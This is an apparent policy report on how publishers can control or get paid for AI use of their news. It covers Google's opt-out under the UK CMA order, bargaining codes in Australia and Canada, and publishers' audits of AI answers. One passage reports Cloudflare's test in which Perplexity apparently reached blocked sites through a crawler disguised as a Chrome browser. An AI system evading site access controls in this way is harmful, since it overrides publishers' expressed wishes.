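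Google's *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners* promises not to use a site's decision to opt out as a ranking signal in ordinary search, but says that sites that opt out will get no traffic from the AI features. That loss could grow. Search Engine Journal's *What Opting Out Of Google’s AI Search Features Means Now* points out that Top Stories, Google's selection of news links, has begun to appear inside AI Overviews. Click data was missing when the control arrived, as Southern (2026) reported in *Google Gives Sites AI Search Opt-Out*, so for months publishers had to guess how many readers they would lose by opting out. Google added the data on 1 December, two days before the CMA's deadline, according to Schwartz (2026) in *New Google Search Console Generative AI Click, Query & Impression Share Data*.

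A paywall doesn't always keep a story out of AI answers. Many newspapers let Googlebot read the full text of paywalled articles so that the articles can rank in search. Some paywalls also send the whole article to the browser and then hide it, so a crawler can still read it. Even when a paywall works, the assistant can often get the story from a free outlet, as Bridgman and Owen found in Canada.

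A network-level block is stronger than robots.txt because the website's server, or a company such as Cloudflare, doesn't send the page. But the crawler has to be identified first, and it can use a false name. The server or company can also check where a request comes from and how the visitor behaves. Checks that are too strict will block some human readers, and accidentally blocking Googlebot can remove the site from search.

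Really Simple Licensing (RSL), a standard launched in September 2025, lets a publisher state terms instead of just refusing. The site's robots.txt points to a machine-readable file containing the terms. A publisher might allow search indexing but ask for payment or credit when an AI product uses an article in an answer. RSL can't enforce those terms, though a network could refuse crawlers whose operators haven't accepted them. The terms might also help in court by making it harder for an AI company to claim it didn't know the publisher's wishes.

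### Do crawlers respect robots.txt?

Most AI crawler traffic seemed to follow robots.txt in 2025, but a growing share did not. TollBit reported that about 13% of AI bots' requests to its clients' sites violated robots.txt in the second quarter of 2025, up from about 3% at the end of 2024. TollBit sells tools for charging crawlers, and its clients aren't a random sample of websites. Some of these requests may have come from programs like ChatGPT-User, which AI companies distinguish from crawlers. But a count based on bots' names misses any crawler that hides its identity.

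Cloudflare ran a more direct test in August 2025. It set up new websites that no search engine had indexed, told all crawlers to stay out, and asked Perplexity about the sites. Perplexity described their content, and Cloudflare reported visits from a crawler posing as an ordinary Chrome browser. ChatGPT's crawler read robots.txt and stopped. Perplexity disputed the findings and argued that Cloudflare had blamed it for another company's traffic. Cloudflare has an interest in the result because it sells protection against bots, but the design was good because no other site could have supplied the content.

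An ordinary answer containing a blocked publisher's material is weak evidence that a crawler broke the rules. In the Tow Center's 2025 test, Perplexity identified many excerpts from publishers that blocked its crawler, but it could have found them on other sites. The Reuters Institute had the same difficulty in 2023. South Africa's News24 began blocking GPTBot on 21 August, yet ChatGPT still listed its headlines on 18 October. Those headlines could have come from a search engine, without OpenAI's crawlers visiting the newspaper's site. By 2 November, ChatGPT's answer included a notice that it couldn't open the site and had relied on search results.

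### Which rules are in force?

In the EU, an opt-out has legal force against *text and data mining*, the automated analysis of large amounts of text. Article 4 of the 2019 Copyright Directive lets companies copy works for this purpose if they have lawful access and the owner has not expressly reserved the right. For online content, the directive lists machine-readable means as one appropriate way to reserve it. Article 53 of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to have a policy for identifying and respecting these reservations. Companies that sign the copyright chapter of the EU's voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, commit to following robots.txt.

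The opt-out rules for text and data mining suit AI training better than live answers. Lawyers disagree about whether fetching an article to base an answer on it counts as text and data mining. Opting out gives publishers no right to a link, and copyright does not stop an assistant from reporting the facts in an article. The European Commission has opened a competition investigation into Google's use of online content for AI, and the CMA says it will take that investigation into account.

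UK copyright law has no comparable opt-out. Its exception for text and data mining covers only non-commercial research, so a company that copies articles in the UK to train a commercial model generally needs permission. In December 2024 the government proposed an exception like the EU's, with an opt-out, but ministers backed away from it after the creative industries objected strongly. In June 2026 the CMA described the government's policy work as "separate and ongoing".

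| Rule | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| EU opt-out from text and data mining | In force |
| AI Act duty to have a copyright policy | In force since August 2025; models released earlier have until August 2027 |
| UK copyright opt-out for AI training | Not law |
| CMA order: control over training and grounding, for whole sites or directories | In force since 3 December 2026 |
| CMA order: attribution, and data on impressions and clicks | In force since 3 December 2026 |
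| CMA order: control over grounding in search for single pages | Due on 3 March 2027 |

The CMA's order rests on competition law and binds only Google. According to the CMA's *Notice Under Section 19(1) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act*, the order protects publishers based anywhere, but only in AI answers shown to people in the UK. It runs until October 2030 unless the CMA changes or revokes it.

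The order also bars Google from getting around an opt-out by acquiring the same content elsewhere, for example, the CMA says, by knowingly paying another company to crawl the site. Google may still use open datasets if their makers obtained the content legally. The Financial Times, the Guardian's owner and others objected that this leaves a loophole. The order also doesn't seem to cover copies on other sites. If the *Millbrook Courier* opts out, Google can presumably keep using Yahoo's version of an article, because Google collected that page from Yahoo with Yahoo's permission.

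The CMA dropped or rejected several ideas that might have made answers more accurate. Its draft guidance expected Google to publish figures on factuality. The CMA removed that expectation because applying it to Google alone could put the company at a disadvantage, and because it had seen no evidence that Google's answers were less factual than those of comparable services. It also declined to require a complaints process for misattribution, partly because the process could involve a large share of several billion websites.

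A publisher worried about errors can withdraw the affected pages. Google argued that the threat of withdrawal already gives it a reason to fix systematic problems, but that removing individual pages might not solve them. Withdrawal can even make an answer worse. If Google misreports the *Courier*'s story about lead in school water and the *Courier* withdraws the story, the next answer may use a worse source.

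Many publishers wanted Google to run separate crawlers for search and AI, as OpenAI does for search and training. The CMA thought this would work about as well as better controls but cost much more, because Google would have to duplicate a lot of crawling. The CMA plans to judge the order by publishers' use of the controls, their traffic, their deals with Google, and the links in AI answers or users' trust in them. It does not list the accuracy of the answers as a measure.

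### What blocking did to publishers' traffic

Zhao and Berman (2026), in *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI*, estimated how blocking affected publishers before Google launched AI Overviews in the United States in May 2024. Their main sample consisted of 30 large news sites, including CNN, the BBC and the New York Times. Of these, 24 eventually blocked AI crawlers, mostly in mid-to-late 2023. Because they blocked at different times, the researchers could compare them with sites that had not yet blocked or never did:

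effect of blocking = change in blockers' traffic − change in other sites' traffic over the same weeks

Both changes start from the week before the block. The researchers repeated the calculation with three sources of traffic data:

| Traffic data | Estimated change within six weeks | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| SimilarWeb | −7.1% | −13.2% to −0.7% |
| Semrush | −6.7% | −13.5% to +0.7% |
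| Comscore | −6.3% | −13.9% to +2.1% |

SimilarWeb's figures might include bot visits, which the block itself would reduce. Comscore tracks browsing by American households, so its estimate concerns human readers, but the interval around that estimate includes zero. A second statistical method gave a smaller Comscore estimate of about 2%.

The researchers checked several other explanations for the fall in blockers' traffic. Before the block, these sites' traffic was not falling relative to that of other sites, and recent losses did not predict which sites would block. When the researchers assigned random blocking dates, they found no comparable fall. Nineteen of the 24 blockers made no other change to robots.txt around the time of the block.

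Even so, the evidence for lasting harm is weak. As more sites blocked AI crawlers, the comparison group shrank towards the six that never did, and the estimates were no longer statistically significant after about 20 weeks. In a larger sample, the researchers found no loss among news sites ranked 101st to 500th by traffic. This result gives a county newspaper little reason to fear blocking crawlers.

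It is also unclear why blocking would reduce traffic so quickly. Zhao and Berman suggest that chatbots mentioned blocked publishers less often, so fewer people thought of visiting them. But blocking GPTBot in September 2023 could not remove a newspaper from models OpenAI had already trained, and several of the largest publishers still allowed ChatGPT-User to open their pages. The fall in traffic, even if real, could therefore have another cause.

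Opting out of AI Overviews is a different decision from opting out of chatbots in 2023, because Google sends publishers far more readers than chatbots did then. Fortune (2026) reports that the CMA found news publishers lost traffic after AI Overviews arrived because fewer people clicked through. A publisher can't reverse that loss by opting out alone, since Google can still write the Overview from other sites.

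Suppose 1,000 people search for news about Millbrook's schools. Without an Overview, 100 click on the *Courier*. With an Overview that cites the *Courier*, 50 click on its ordinary link and 10 on the link in the Overview. If the *Courier* opts out and other outlets don't, it gets only the 50 clicks on its ordinary link. If every outlet opted out and Google stopped showing an Overview, the *Courier* might get its 100 clicks back. But no outlet gains by opting out first, which may be why some respondents told the CMA that publishers could feel unable to opt out in practice.

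### What the assistant uses instead

In 2023, the Reuters Institute asked ChatGPT for the latest headlines from 24 leading news brands in five countries. It got full answers for 11 brands, limited answers or none for another 11, and answers that varied for two. When ChatGPT couldn't open the Guardian's site, it suggested Ground News, which compares coverage from many outlets, and a site that collects images of front pages. For other outlets, it used snippets from search results. The author stressed that the test was not academic research. ChatGPT's search has also changed a lot since then.

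Those users had asked for a particular newspaper, so they could see that something was missing. A parent who asks whether the school's water is safe doesn't name a newspaper and may get no hint that the best report was unavailable. Several things could take the *Courier*'s place:

| Replacement | Likely effect on the answer |
|---|---|
| Yahoo's authorised copy | Little change, unless the *Courier* has corrected its story since |
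| Another newspaper's own investigation | Possibly as good or better |
| A quick rewrite | The main fact survives, but details may be lost or wrong |
| The county's press release | Accurate numbers, perhaps, but nothing about how long officials had known |
| Last year's test results | Out of date, and possibly reassuring when they shouldn't be |
| Nothing relevant | A refusal, or a guess from the model's memory |

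Relying on press releases is a particular problem when the missing coverage is investigative journalism. If the only outlet to report misconduct opts out, the best source left for an AI answer may be the institution it reported on.

There is little direct evidence of how often these replacements make answers worse. Cloudflare noted that when it successfully blocked Perplexity's disguised crawler, Perplexity used other sources and gave less specific answers. Cloudflare did not report how many of those answers were wrong. In the test by Suzgun and colleagues, results on the Hindi questions showed that assistants can do worse when they rely on substitute sources, but the test did not isolate the effect of blocking.

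Google's page-level control could allow a much better experiment. From March 2027, a newspaper could withdraw a random half of its new articles from Google's AI features and ask the same kinds of questions about both halves. Because the withdrawn articles would be chosen at random, any clear difference in accuracy would come from the opt-out. The newspaper would also have to record which source replaced each withdrawn article, because a copy of the article and a press release have such different effects.

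The CMA accepted that withdrawals could reduce the quality of Google's AI models but did not expect a significant effect, because Google has a huge index and can pay for content. That seems reasonable for most national news, which many outlets cover. If each outlet independently had a 50% chance of opting out, the chance of losing every source for a story would be about 0.1% with ten outlets, 25% with two and 50% with one. Newspapers with the same owner tend to block together, so the risk is higher when one company dominates local news. An average over millions of questions could therefore show almost no harm while answers about Millbrook got much worse.

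### Bargaining power and the public

According to the CMA's press release, the opt-out puts publishers "in a stronger position to negotiate content deals" with Google (CMA). For a large publisher, even a small increase in the chance of a deal could justify blocking. Suppose a newspaper has 10 million visits a week and earns two cents from each. If blocking reduces those visits by 7% for 20 weeks, the newspaper loses $280,000. If the deal it wants is worth $20 million, blocking breaks even if it raises the chance of that deal by 1.4 percentage points. Zhao and Berman also suggest that some publishers may accept a short-term loss of traffic to strengthen their position in later negotiations. Publishers' blocks seem to have contributed to Anthropic's decision to buy data from AP.

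The *Courier* has less to gain. An assistant may have no good substitute for its reporting, which should make its refusal valuable, but few users ask about Millbrook, so the AI company may never notice the gap. The gap will also be small if Yahoo's copy stays available.

Publishers would also have more leverage if readers could easily switch to another search engine. Before the CMA's final decision, the Knight-Georgetown Institute (KGI, 2026) argued that the proposed rules for Google would do little to open up distribution or give competitors important data. If Google has no strong competitors, a publisher that refuses its terms has few other ways to reach Google's users.

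The public loses something when a trusted newsroom opts out, even if the refusal is fair. In IPPR's test, for example, the BBC was absent from ChatGPT's answers. The choice is particularly hard for public broadcasters because their job is to inform people, including those who now get their news from AI. But staying in doesn't guarantee that an assistant will report their work accurately.

Giving journalism away can also harm the public. Friedmann argues in *Great Disappearance Acts* (2026) that AI search deprives websites of the visitors who bring in advertising and subscriptions. If that leads the *Courier* to cut its only investigative reporter, the next water problem may go undiscovered, and AI assistants won't be able to report it. Opting out could improve answers in the long run if it led to payments that kept such reporters employed. But a publisher that opts out and never gets a deal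 makes today's answers worse without earning anything for future reporting.

Page-level controls should make the choice less stark. The *Courier* could leave urgent safety stories available to Google's AI features and withhold its columns and restaurant guides. But it would have to give away some of its most useful work, and an AI company that already gets the lead investigation for free may not pay much for the rest.

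## Do bargaining codes change the answers or only who gets paid?

A publisher can opt out of having an AI company use its articles. A bargaining code instead leaves the articles available and pushes the platform to pay for them. Governments wrote the existing codes for search engines and social networks, and the codes don't fit AI assistants well.

### Australia's 2021 code

Australia passed the first such law in 2021. The code's duties apply only to platforms that the government has *designated*, after considering their bargaining power and the deals they have already signed. According to Abkiewicz's (2021) slides for Australia's competition regulator, the ACCC, a news business registers by passing tests of its revenue, content, professional standards and audience. It can then open talks with a designated platform, and if the talks fail, the dispute goes to mediation and finally to arbitration.

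The arbitrators decide how much the platform pays, normally by choosing between the two sides' final offers. Suppose a newspaper group asks for A$10 million a year, Google offers A$4 million, and the panel thinks the news is worth A$6 million. The panel will pick Google's offer because it is closer. If the group had asked for A$7 million, it would have won. Extreme offers tend to lose, so both sides have a reason to settle early. But because the panel decides only the price, a publisher can't use arbitration to win a corrections clause.

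The threat of designation was enough to get platforms to sign deals. By December 2022 the government had designated no platforms, but they had signed more than 30 deals outside the code, according to Information Age's *Tech media bargaining code a success*. The official review, the Australian Treasury's *News Media and Digital Platforms Mandatory Bargaining Code*, judged that Google and Meta would have been highly unlikely to sign them without the code. The reviewers did not see the confidential contracts, so they couldn't tell whether any promised links or credit.

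A platform could also avoid the code by carrying no news. Facebook tried this in February 2021, when it blocked news in Australia for about a week, and in 2024 its owner, Meta, said it would not renew its Australian deals.

### A charge that applies with or without news

The News Bargaining Incentive, which took effect on 27 August 2026 according to the tax office (the ATO's *News bargaining incentive*), makes dropping news pointless. The terms appear in KPMG's *Australia* (2026). The law covers corporate groups that earn more than A$250 million a year from digital advertising on large search or social media services in Australia. A large search service has more than 10 million monthly Australian users, and a large social network more than 5 million. These groups owe 2.75% of that advertising revenue, and they can reduce the bill by paying news publishers:

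amount still owed = charge − the sum of (uplift × payment) over all publishers

The uplift is 1.5 for most publishers and 2 for small and medium ones, which have turnover up to about A$50 million. No publisher can account for more than a quarter of the charge, and the platform gets no reduction unless it pays at least eight separate publishing groups.

Suppose a platform has A$4 billion in relevant advertising revenue and therefore owes A$110 million. Its options look like this:

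| What the platform does | Goes to publishers in deals | Charge still owed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs no deals, whether or not it carries news | A$0 | A$110m | A$110m |
| Pays one large publisher A$60m | A$60m | A$110m | A$170m |
| Pays eight large publishers A$5m each | A$40m | A$50m | A$90m |
| Pays eight large publishers about A$9.2m each | A$73m | A$0 | A$73m |
| Pays eight small publishers about A$6.9m each | A$55m | A$0 | A$55m |

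The rule of eight is weaker than it looks because four large publishers could use up the whole reduction between them, at about A$18 million each. KPMG mentions no minimum size for the other four deals, though the law's anti-avoidance provisions might catch token contracts. A week before the law passed, media researchers at the University of Technology Sydney published a comment calling an earlier draft "deeply flawed" because it let four recipients take everything (UTS, 2026).

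When the rate was still 2.5%, Assistant Treasurer Daniel Mulino estimated that publishers would get A$200–250 million a year if platforms signed deals and A$350–400 million if they paid the charge instead (Australian Government, *Press conference, Canberra*). The final rate would raise both figures by a tenth. So publishers as a group would get more money if platforms refused to negotiate, but it would go to different publishers.

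According to the Australian Government's *Support for Australian journalism passes parliament*, a deal counts towards a period only if the platform finalises it before its financial reporting period ends. Google and Meta report by calendar year, so their next deadline is 31 December 2026.

### Paying for reporters

The charges platforms pay go into a fund for journalism. A later analysis by Julie Eisenberg (UTS, 2026) explains how the government will divide it. The news agency Australian Associated Press gets 5%, and another 5% goes to grants for very small organisations. The other 90% goes to registered publishers in proportion to their full-time editorial staff. Each staff member counts as 1.2 if they work for a small, regional or remote business or one serving diverse communities.

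If the fund held A$400 million and publishers claimed for 10,000 weighted staff, each weighted staff member would bring in A$36,000. A regional newspaper with five reporters, like the *Millbrook Courier*, would count as having six and receive A$216,000. That could pay for two or three more reporters, more than any announced AI licensing deal has offered a newspaper of that size.

The definition of editorial staff includes people who discover, investigate, verify, record or report important news, along with the editors in charge of it. It excludes presenters and people whose main job is opinion or commentary. Unlike an equal split among everyone who carried a fact, this formula doesn't favour opinion over reporting or reduce a newspaper's payment when Yahoo republishes its story. However, it doesn't pay the newspaper more if its story turns out to be right, and someone who mostly rewrites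 other outlets' news might well count as "reporting" it.

Publishers must state that they plan to keep their staff numbers, then maintain them for a year, with some allowance for vacancies beyond their control. So the fund could affect AI answers by increasing the amount of local news an assistant can find. This is probably the best argument that codes improve answers, though the effect is indirect and would take years to appear. If platforms choose deals over the charge, the fund will be empty and publishers will be paid without those staffing rules.

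### Does the Australian law cover assistants?

The law covers Google Search, including its AI Overviews. Whether it covers an assistant like ChatGPT depends on how one reads the definition of a search service. KPMG says the law leaves out stand-alone AI services that answer "without conducting an underlying internet search", which suggests that a chatbot with search could be covered. But according to a law firm's summary, JWS's *Changes to Australia's news media bargaining laws* (2026), a search service must not rely solely or primarily on large language models, although it may use them to summarise or interpret results.

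Under the second interpretation, the law would not cover ChatGPT and Perplexity even when they search the web, which fits the government's stated intention better. Mulino said at the press conference that ministers had "consciously separated" the scheme from AI. In the Australian Treasury's *Interview with James O’Loghlin, Afternoons, ABC Radio* (2026), he explained that platforms share news, while AI "harvests information" and often makes something new from it, and that a separate copyright process would deal with that use. He had no timetable for that process.

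Leaving out assistants could gradually weaken the scheme. If a fifth of Google's search advertising moved to chatbots that the law doesn't cover, the charge would eventually fall by a fifth. Adding assistants to the list wouldn't fix this on its own, because the charge is based only on advertising revenue. A company earning A$500 million from Australian subscriptions and A$20 million from advertising would be well below the A$250 million threshold.

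A platform the law already covers might still meet its obligations by buying news for AI answers. JWS reports that payments count if they support news production or relate to news the platform makes publicly available online. A payment from Google for articles in AI Overviews would seem to qualify. The law could therefore lead to grounding deals that wouldn't otherwise exist, but Google would get the same reduction for a deal that had no effect on AI answers.

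### Canada's law and Meta's withdrawal

Canada's Online News Act, adopted in June 2023, resembles Australia's code, with mandatory bargaining and final-offer arbitration over money, but it has no designation step. The Act covers platforms that meet criteria set by law and regulation, and a platform can be exempted if it reaches fair agreements with a wide enough range of news businesses.

Google and Meta threatened to drop Canadian news. Google eventually agreed to pay C$100 million a year, adjusted for inflation, to a single collective, although the government had estimated Google would owe about C$172 million. In October 2024, Canada's broadcasting regulator exempted Google from bargaining for five years. The collective distributes the money mostly based on the hours journalists work. Private broadcasters can receive up to 30% and the public broadcaster, CBC/Radio-Canada, up to 7%.

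As it had threatened, Meta began removing news from Facebook and Instagram in Canada on 1 August 2023. Because the Act applies only to platforms that make news available, Meta owed nothing. The decision makes sense if news earned Meta less than the law would have cost it. Publishers needed Facebook's readers more than Facebook needed their articles, and the law was supposed to correct that imbalance.

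The regulations covered companies that operate in a search or social media market and have at least C$1 billion in global revenue and 20 million monthly Canadian users. An assistant that quotes and links to articles arguably "makes news available" in the Act's broad sense, but a chatbot company would come under the Act only if the regulator treated its product as a search engine or a social network. Google's payment has the same weakness as any other flat fee because it doesn't depend on how AI Overviews use Canadian journalism.

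### What Canadians saw instead

In *Old News, New Reality* (2024), the Media Ecosystem Observatory, the Canadian research group that Bridgman and Owen work with, studied the effects of Meta's withdrawal over a year. Canadian news outlets lost about 85% of their engagement (likes, comments and shares) on Facebook and Instagram. They didn't make up the loss elsewhere, and their engagement across all social media fell by 43%. About 30% of the local outlets previously active on social media stopped posting. The group estimated that people saw Canadian news on Facebook and Instagram about 11 million fewer times a day.

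Most Canadians in the group's surveys were unaware of the ban. Meta blocked links to news but not screenshots of it, so some people kept seeing news. A related study of political groups on Facebook, which Reuters reported in April 2024, found that engagement with images such as memes tripled after the links disappeared, to about the level news posts used to have.

Reuters also reported figures from NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites. Unreliable sources received 2.2% of Canadian Facebook users' engagement with news in the 90 days before the ban and 6.9% in the 90 days after. The share could have risen simply because people engaged less with reliable sources. Suppose users engage with reliable sources 978 times and unreliable ones 22 times. If engagement with reliable sources falls by 70%, to about 293, and engagement with unreliable ones stays at 22, the unreliable share rises to 7%.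 The figures therefore show that the remaining engagement was with less reliable sources on average, but not that people saw more misinformation.

### Could an assistant drop the news?

When Facebook drops news, other posts fill the feed, but an AI assistant can usually find another account of the same story. If a law made an AI company pay for Canadian journalism, the company could stop using Canadian outlets and answer from foreign newspapers, government websites and Wikipedia. Its users would be even less likely to notice than Facebook users were, because the answers would still look complete.

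Canadian outlets would probably lose less traffic than they did when Meta blocked news there, because they get few readers from chatbots. As with opt-outs, answers would probably suffer most on stories that only one local outlet had covered.

How a bargaining code affects the answers depends largely on what triggers payment. If a company owes money when it links to a newspaper or quotes from it, the cheapest way to comply is to remove the links and paraphrase. The law would then make attribution worse, and perhaps accuracy too.

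Australia's newer law doesn't create this problem, because a platform owes the charge whether or not it links to anyone. A version for AI companies could charge a percentage of all their revenue in the country, including subscriptions. CCIA, a technology industry group, objects to this feature in *Australia’s Final News Bargaining Tax Revisions Fail to Address Fundamental Concerns* (2026), arguing that a charge on platforms that carry no news has no meaningful connection to any benefit they get from news. That is a fair description, but if the charge were tied more closely to that benefit, platforms could more easily escape it by dropping news.

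The industry group also says the law discriminates against American companies and wants US officials to prepare trade measures. Mulino replied in the Australian Treasury's *Interview with Patricia Karvelas, Afternoon Briefing, ABC* (2026) that the thresholds apply to companies from any country and that the law also covers TikTok. A government considering a similar charge on AI companies should expect the same dispute, since many of the largest are American.

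Brazil's Senate took a more direct approach in December 2024, when it passed an AI bill that would make developers pay copyright holders for protected works used in building AI systems, and sent it to the lower house. This payment right wouldn't oblige an assistant to name the outlet behind an answer. In South Africa, a competition inquiry ended in November 2025 with a package from Google worth R688 million over five years for the country's media, which shows that a regulator can get money from a platform without a bargaining code.

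### Duties beyond payment

The Australian and Canadian laws do contain a few duties that concern how platforms treat news, and none of these requires accuracy:

| Law | Money | Credit or prominence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia's 2021 code | Designated platforms must bargain and accept arbitration | Advance notice of major algorithm changes; no retaliation against publishers that use the code | None |
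| Australia's 2026 incentive | Large platforms must pay a charge or sign deals | None | None |
| Canada's Online News Act | Covered platforms must bargain and accept arbitration, unless exempt | No unjust discrimination or undue preference among news businesses | None |

The most promising idea comes from Australia, where the ACCC's *Q&As Draft news media and digital platforms mandatory bargaining code* (2020) lists "appropriately recognising original news content" among the draft's minimum standards. A similar duty might require an AI assistant to name the *Courier* even when its answer comes from Yahoo's copy. But the standards could bind only a designated platform, so they had no force while Google and Meta were signing their deals.

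Canada's ban on undue preference is hard to apply to AI assistants. An assistant might cite a licensed newspaper more often because the contract gives the assistant a better feed, and it is unclear whether that is undue preference or just the result of better access. A regulator would need to know how the assistant ranked its sources, and even then might not be able to say which ranking was neutral. The ban also wouldn't help publishers if an assistant treated them all equally badly.

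By comparison, the UK's order for Google regulates attribution directly, without making Google pay for anything. A law can also require payment without requiring attribution.

### IPPR's plan for AI news

IPPR wants the British government to make AI companies pay for news through collective licences that include a wide range of publishers. It also proposes standard "nutrition labels" on AI news answers and a public-interest AI news service led by the BBC. It argues for acting soon partly because publishers expect their traffic from search engines to fall by 43% in three years. The summary of its full report, *AI's got news for you* (2026), adds that assistants' choice of sources "can change overnight". A publisher that depends on being cited could therefore lose its income without doing anything differently.

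Like the private collectives, such a licence would let the *Courier* join without negotiating on its own. The Public Interest News Foundation's *Could AI be a ‘force for good’ in local news?* reports that IPPR also wants an independent taskforce of broadcasters, print publishers and local outlets to agree on how to license local news. Broader access could improve answers about places that only one newspaper covers, but it would not make an assistant use that newspaper's articles or describe them correctly. Members would also still have to agree on how to split the money.

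How much paying publishers improves AI answers depends on what the payment buys. Owen Meredith of the News Media Association, which represents British publishers, argues that paid journalism "enables AI to be accurate and up to date", but a licence that only adds another permitted copy of a widely reported story does little to change the answers.

The labels would show users where AI answers come from and how they are shaped. They are the part of IPPR's plan most likely to affect credit, although much depends on what they include. A label that named only Yahoo News would not solve the *Courier*'s problem. A more useful one would name the original publisher and show whether the assistant had read the whole article and whether its maker pays for the article. Labels could also backfire if they increased trust even when they were wrong, as the links did in Li and Aral's experiment. Someone would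 have to check a sample of labels against the sources and penalise false ones.

### Who gains, and who decides?

Critics of these payments can point to several examples from Australia. In early August the government lowered the cap on how much of a platform's charge one publisher could account for, from 25% to 17%. Nine and News Corp objected that this undervalued the companies that employ the most journalists, and the government restored the 25% cap, according to AdNews' *Last minute News Bargaining Incentive tweaks 'a meaningful improvement'* (2026). A publisher with platform deals can also claim from the fund for the same staff. Eisenberg concludes that every likely outcome seems to benefit the larger players, and that platforms can still choose whom they pay.

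The large publishers have a point about staff, since if the purpose is to support reporting, a company with a thousand reporters should presumably get more than one with five. But bargaining gives them a second advantage, because a platform will sign first with the publishers that can do it the most political harm. The double uplift for small publishers works against this. In the example above, wiping out the charge costs the platform A$55 million with small publishers and A$73 million with large ones, so a platform that cared only about cost would start with the small ones.

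The objection about press independence is harder to answer with a formula. Ministers who want good coverage gain some influence over the income of the people covering them. In Australia the minister can change the staff weightings by regulation, define which communities count as diverse, and alter the payment threshold. The law limits this power, since the minister can't raise the weighting for one friendly newspaper without raising it for everyone in the same category, and Parliament gets an annual report on the payments. But a government could still favour a whole category that supported it, or let publishers know before an election that it was reviewing the formula.

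IPPR's BBC-led service would face a similar problem, since the government helps decide how the BBC is funded. Labels and a duty to credit original reporting would avoid it, because they don't give any publisher public money or a payment that ministers can adjust. A regulator would still need to judge whether an assistant had named the right newspaper, but that is a factual question outsiders could check.

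## Can publishers be credible auditors of companies they license to?

Publishers can be credible about individual mistakes, because anyone can compare an assistant's answer with the article it cites. Their claims about how often an assistant is wrong, or which assistant is best, are harder to trust, because those results depend on which questions the publisher asked, how strictly it scored the answers and whether it would have published a different result. A publisher that has a licensing deal, hopes for one or is suing an AI company has a financial interest in all three.

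### What publishers stand to gain

Suppose an AI company pays the *Millbrook Courier* $200,000 a year, and the *Courier* finds that the company's assistant keeps getting its stories wrong. The paper could lose its contract if it publishes this, and no outsider will notice if it stays quiet. A few months before renewal, though, it could use the same errors to bargain for a higher fee or a requirement that the company correct mistakes. The *Courier* might also be glad to publish the errors of a rival assistant whose maker has no deal with it, since those errors make a licence look worth buying.

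A publisher suing an AI company gains from finding faults in the company's answers, because invented quotations are evidence of harm. Publishers that want a deal benefit from showing that answers are worse without their journalism.

Few large publishers are free of conflicts of interest when auditing AI companies. The Reuters Institute reports that publishers have been picking one of two options, signing licensing deals or suing, and that some do both. The New York Times is suing OpenAI and licensing to Amazon, so it might have reason to be hard on ChatGPT and gentle with Alexa. Press Gazette counts about a dozen claims against OpenAI and about six against Perplexity. Because the licensing contracts are confidential, outsiders can't tell whether any of them stops a publisher from releasing tests of its customer's products.

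### Honest scores, misleading results

An auditor can score every answer correctly and still mislead readers by choosing which results to release. Suppose an assistant gets 20% of news questions wrong, and a publisher tests it on 100 questions a month for a year. By chance alone, the error rate will typically be about 27% in the worst month and 14% in the best. If a publisher suing the AI company released only the worst month, and one with a licensing deal released only the best, the first would report about twice the error rate of the second, even if both had the same data.

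The choice of questions can matter even more. *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) describes research by Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich and others on how models respond to false narratives. The models rejected 93% of the narratives that at least one certified fact-checker had addressed and 76% of the rest. An auditor could therefore raise the failure rate from 7% to 24% by testing only narratives that no certified fact-checker had addressed. Both tests would be useful, but each on its own would give readers a very different impression of the models.

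Hiding the assistants' names from the people who score the answers prevents favouritism in scoring, but not in the auditor's choice of questions or its decision whether to publish.

### Four auditors

Four recent audits came from organizations with quite different interests. The EBU and BBC study and the Tow Center's citation test, which CJR published, both date from 2025. In August 2026, the American broadcaster NPR worked with the ratings company NewsGuard to test chatbots on foreign propaganda. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports the results. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, from the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, followed in October.

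| Audit | Auditor's interest | Who chose the questions | Who scored the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| EBU and BBC | Assistants use the broadcasters' work, mostly without paying | The BBC and EBU, from people's real searches | The broadcasters' own journalists |
| NPR and NewsGuard | NPR publishes news; NewsGuard sells data to AI companies | NewsGuard | NPR |
| Tow Center | Part of a journalism school, with foundation funding | Its researchers, from randomly chosen articles | Its researchers, by fixed rules |
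| Full Fact | Publishes fact-checks and builds AI tools | Full Fact | Its own staff |

### Broadcasters scoring answers about their own work

In the EBU study, 271 journalists scored AI assistants' answers to questions that asked the assistants to use reporting from the journalists' own employers. The BBC had a particularly large stake in the results. It blocked AI crawlers and threatened to sue Perplexity in 2025. In February 2026 it still had no AI licensing deal, according to Press Gazette's *UK news giants form Nato for news group to defend against AI*, but it had just helped found the publishers' coalition SPUR. The coalition will not set prices, though it may take a position on whether AI companies should pay per crawl or per answer. The BBC therefore appears to want a market in which it could sell its content to AI companies.

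In the study's foreword, the head of the BBC's generative AI programme and the EBU's deputy director-general ask for more control for publishers and prominent links to their articles. They also want regulators to consider how easily people can find public broadcasters' content in assistants. A high error rate helps their case, even though an assistant could display the BBC prominently and still misquote it.

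But the results don't look like an attack on the BBC's opponents. Perplexity, which the BBC had threatened, did best, with significant problems in 30% of its answers, compared with 36% for ChatGPT, 37% for Copilot and 76% for Gemini. The BBC found problems in 37% of the answers it scored, compared with 45% across all the broadcasters, though its figure may leave out some types of problem, and assistants may do better in English. It also reported that assistants had improved since its first test, which weakens its case for urgent action.

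The way the organisers chose questions probably helped the assistants. They kept the popular searches that the most broadcasters had covered, without considering difficulty. They also had to agree on the questions well in advance, which explains why fewer of them were about fast-moving stories.

The broadcasters hid the assistants' names from the journalists, but journalists who used the assistants regularly might have guessed some of the names. Participants reported that Copilot's answers tended to be short with few links, while ChatGPT and Perplexity wrote longer ones with more headings and lists. After scoring, each broadcaster's project team checked every significant problem its journalists had reported. This check removes false alarms but doesn't find problems that journalists missed, so any change it made to the total was probably a reduction.

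It remains unclear whether the journalists scored too strictly. They found a significant problem in 45% of answers and at least a minor one in 81%, so the results depend heavily on where they drew the line between the two. They knew that each answer concerned their own employer, and they may have judged small distortions more harshly than an outsider would. The study can't show whether they did, because only the broadcasters' staff scored the answers.

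### NewsGuard's customers

NewsGuard sells reliability ratings of news sites and a catalogue of false claims, and it markets both to AI companies that want to keep falsehoods out of their answers. Microsoft, which makes Copilot and Bing, has licensed NewsGuard's data, though it is unclear whether it still does. NewsGuard therefore tests companies that are, or might become, its customers.

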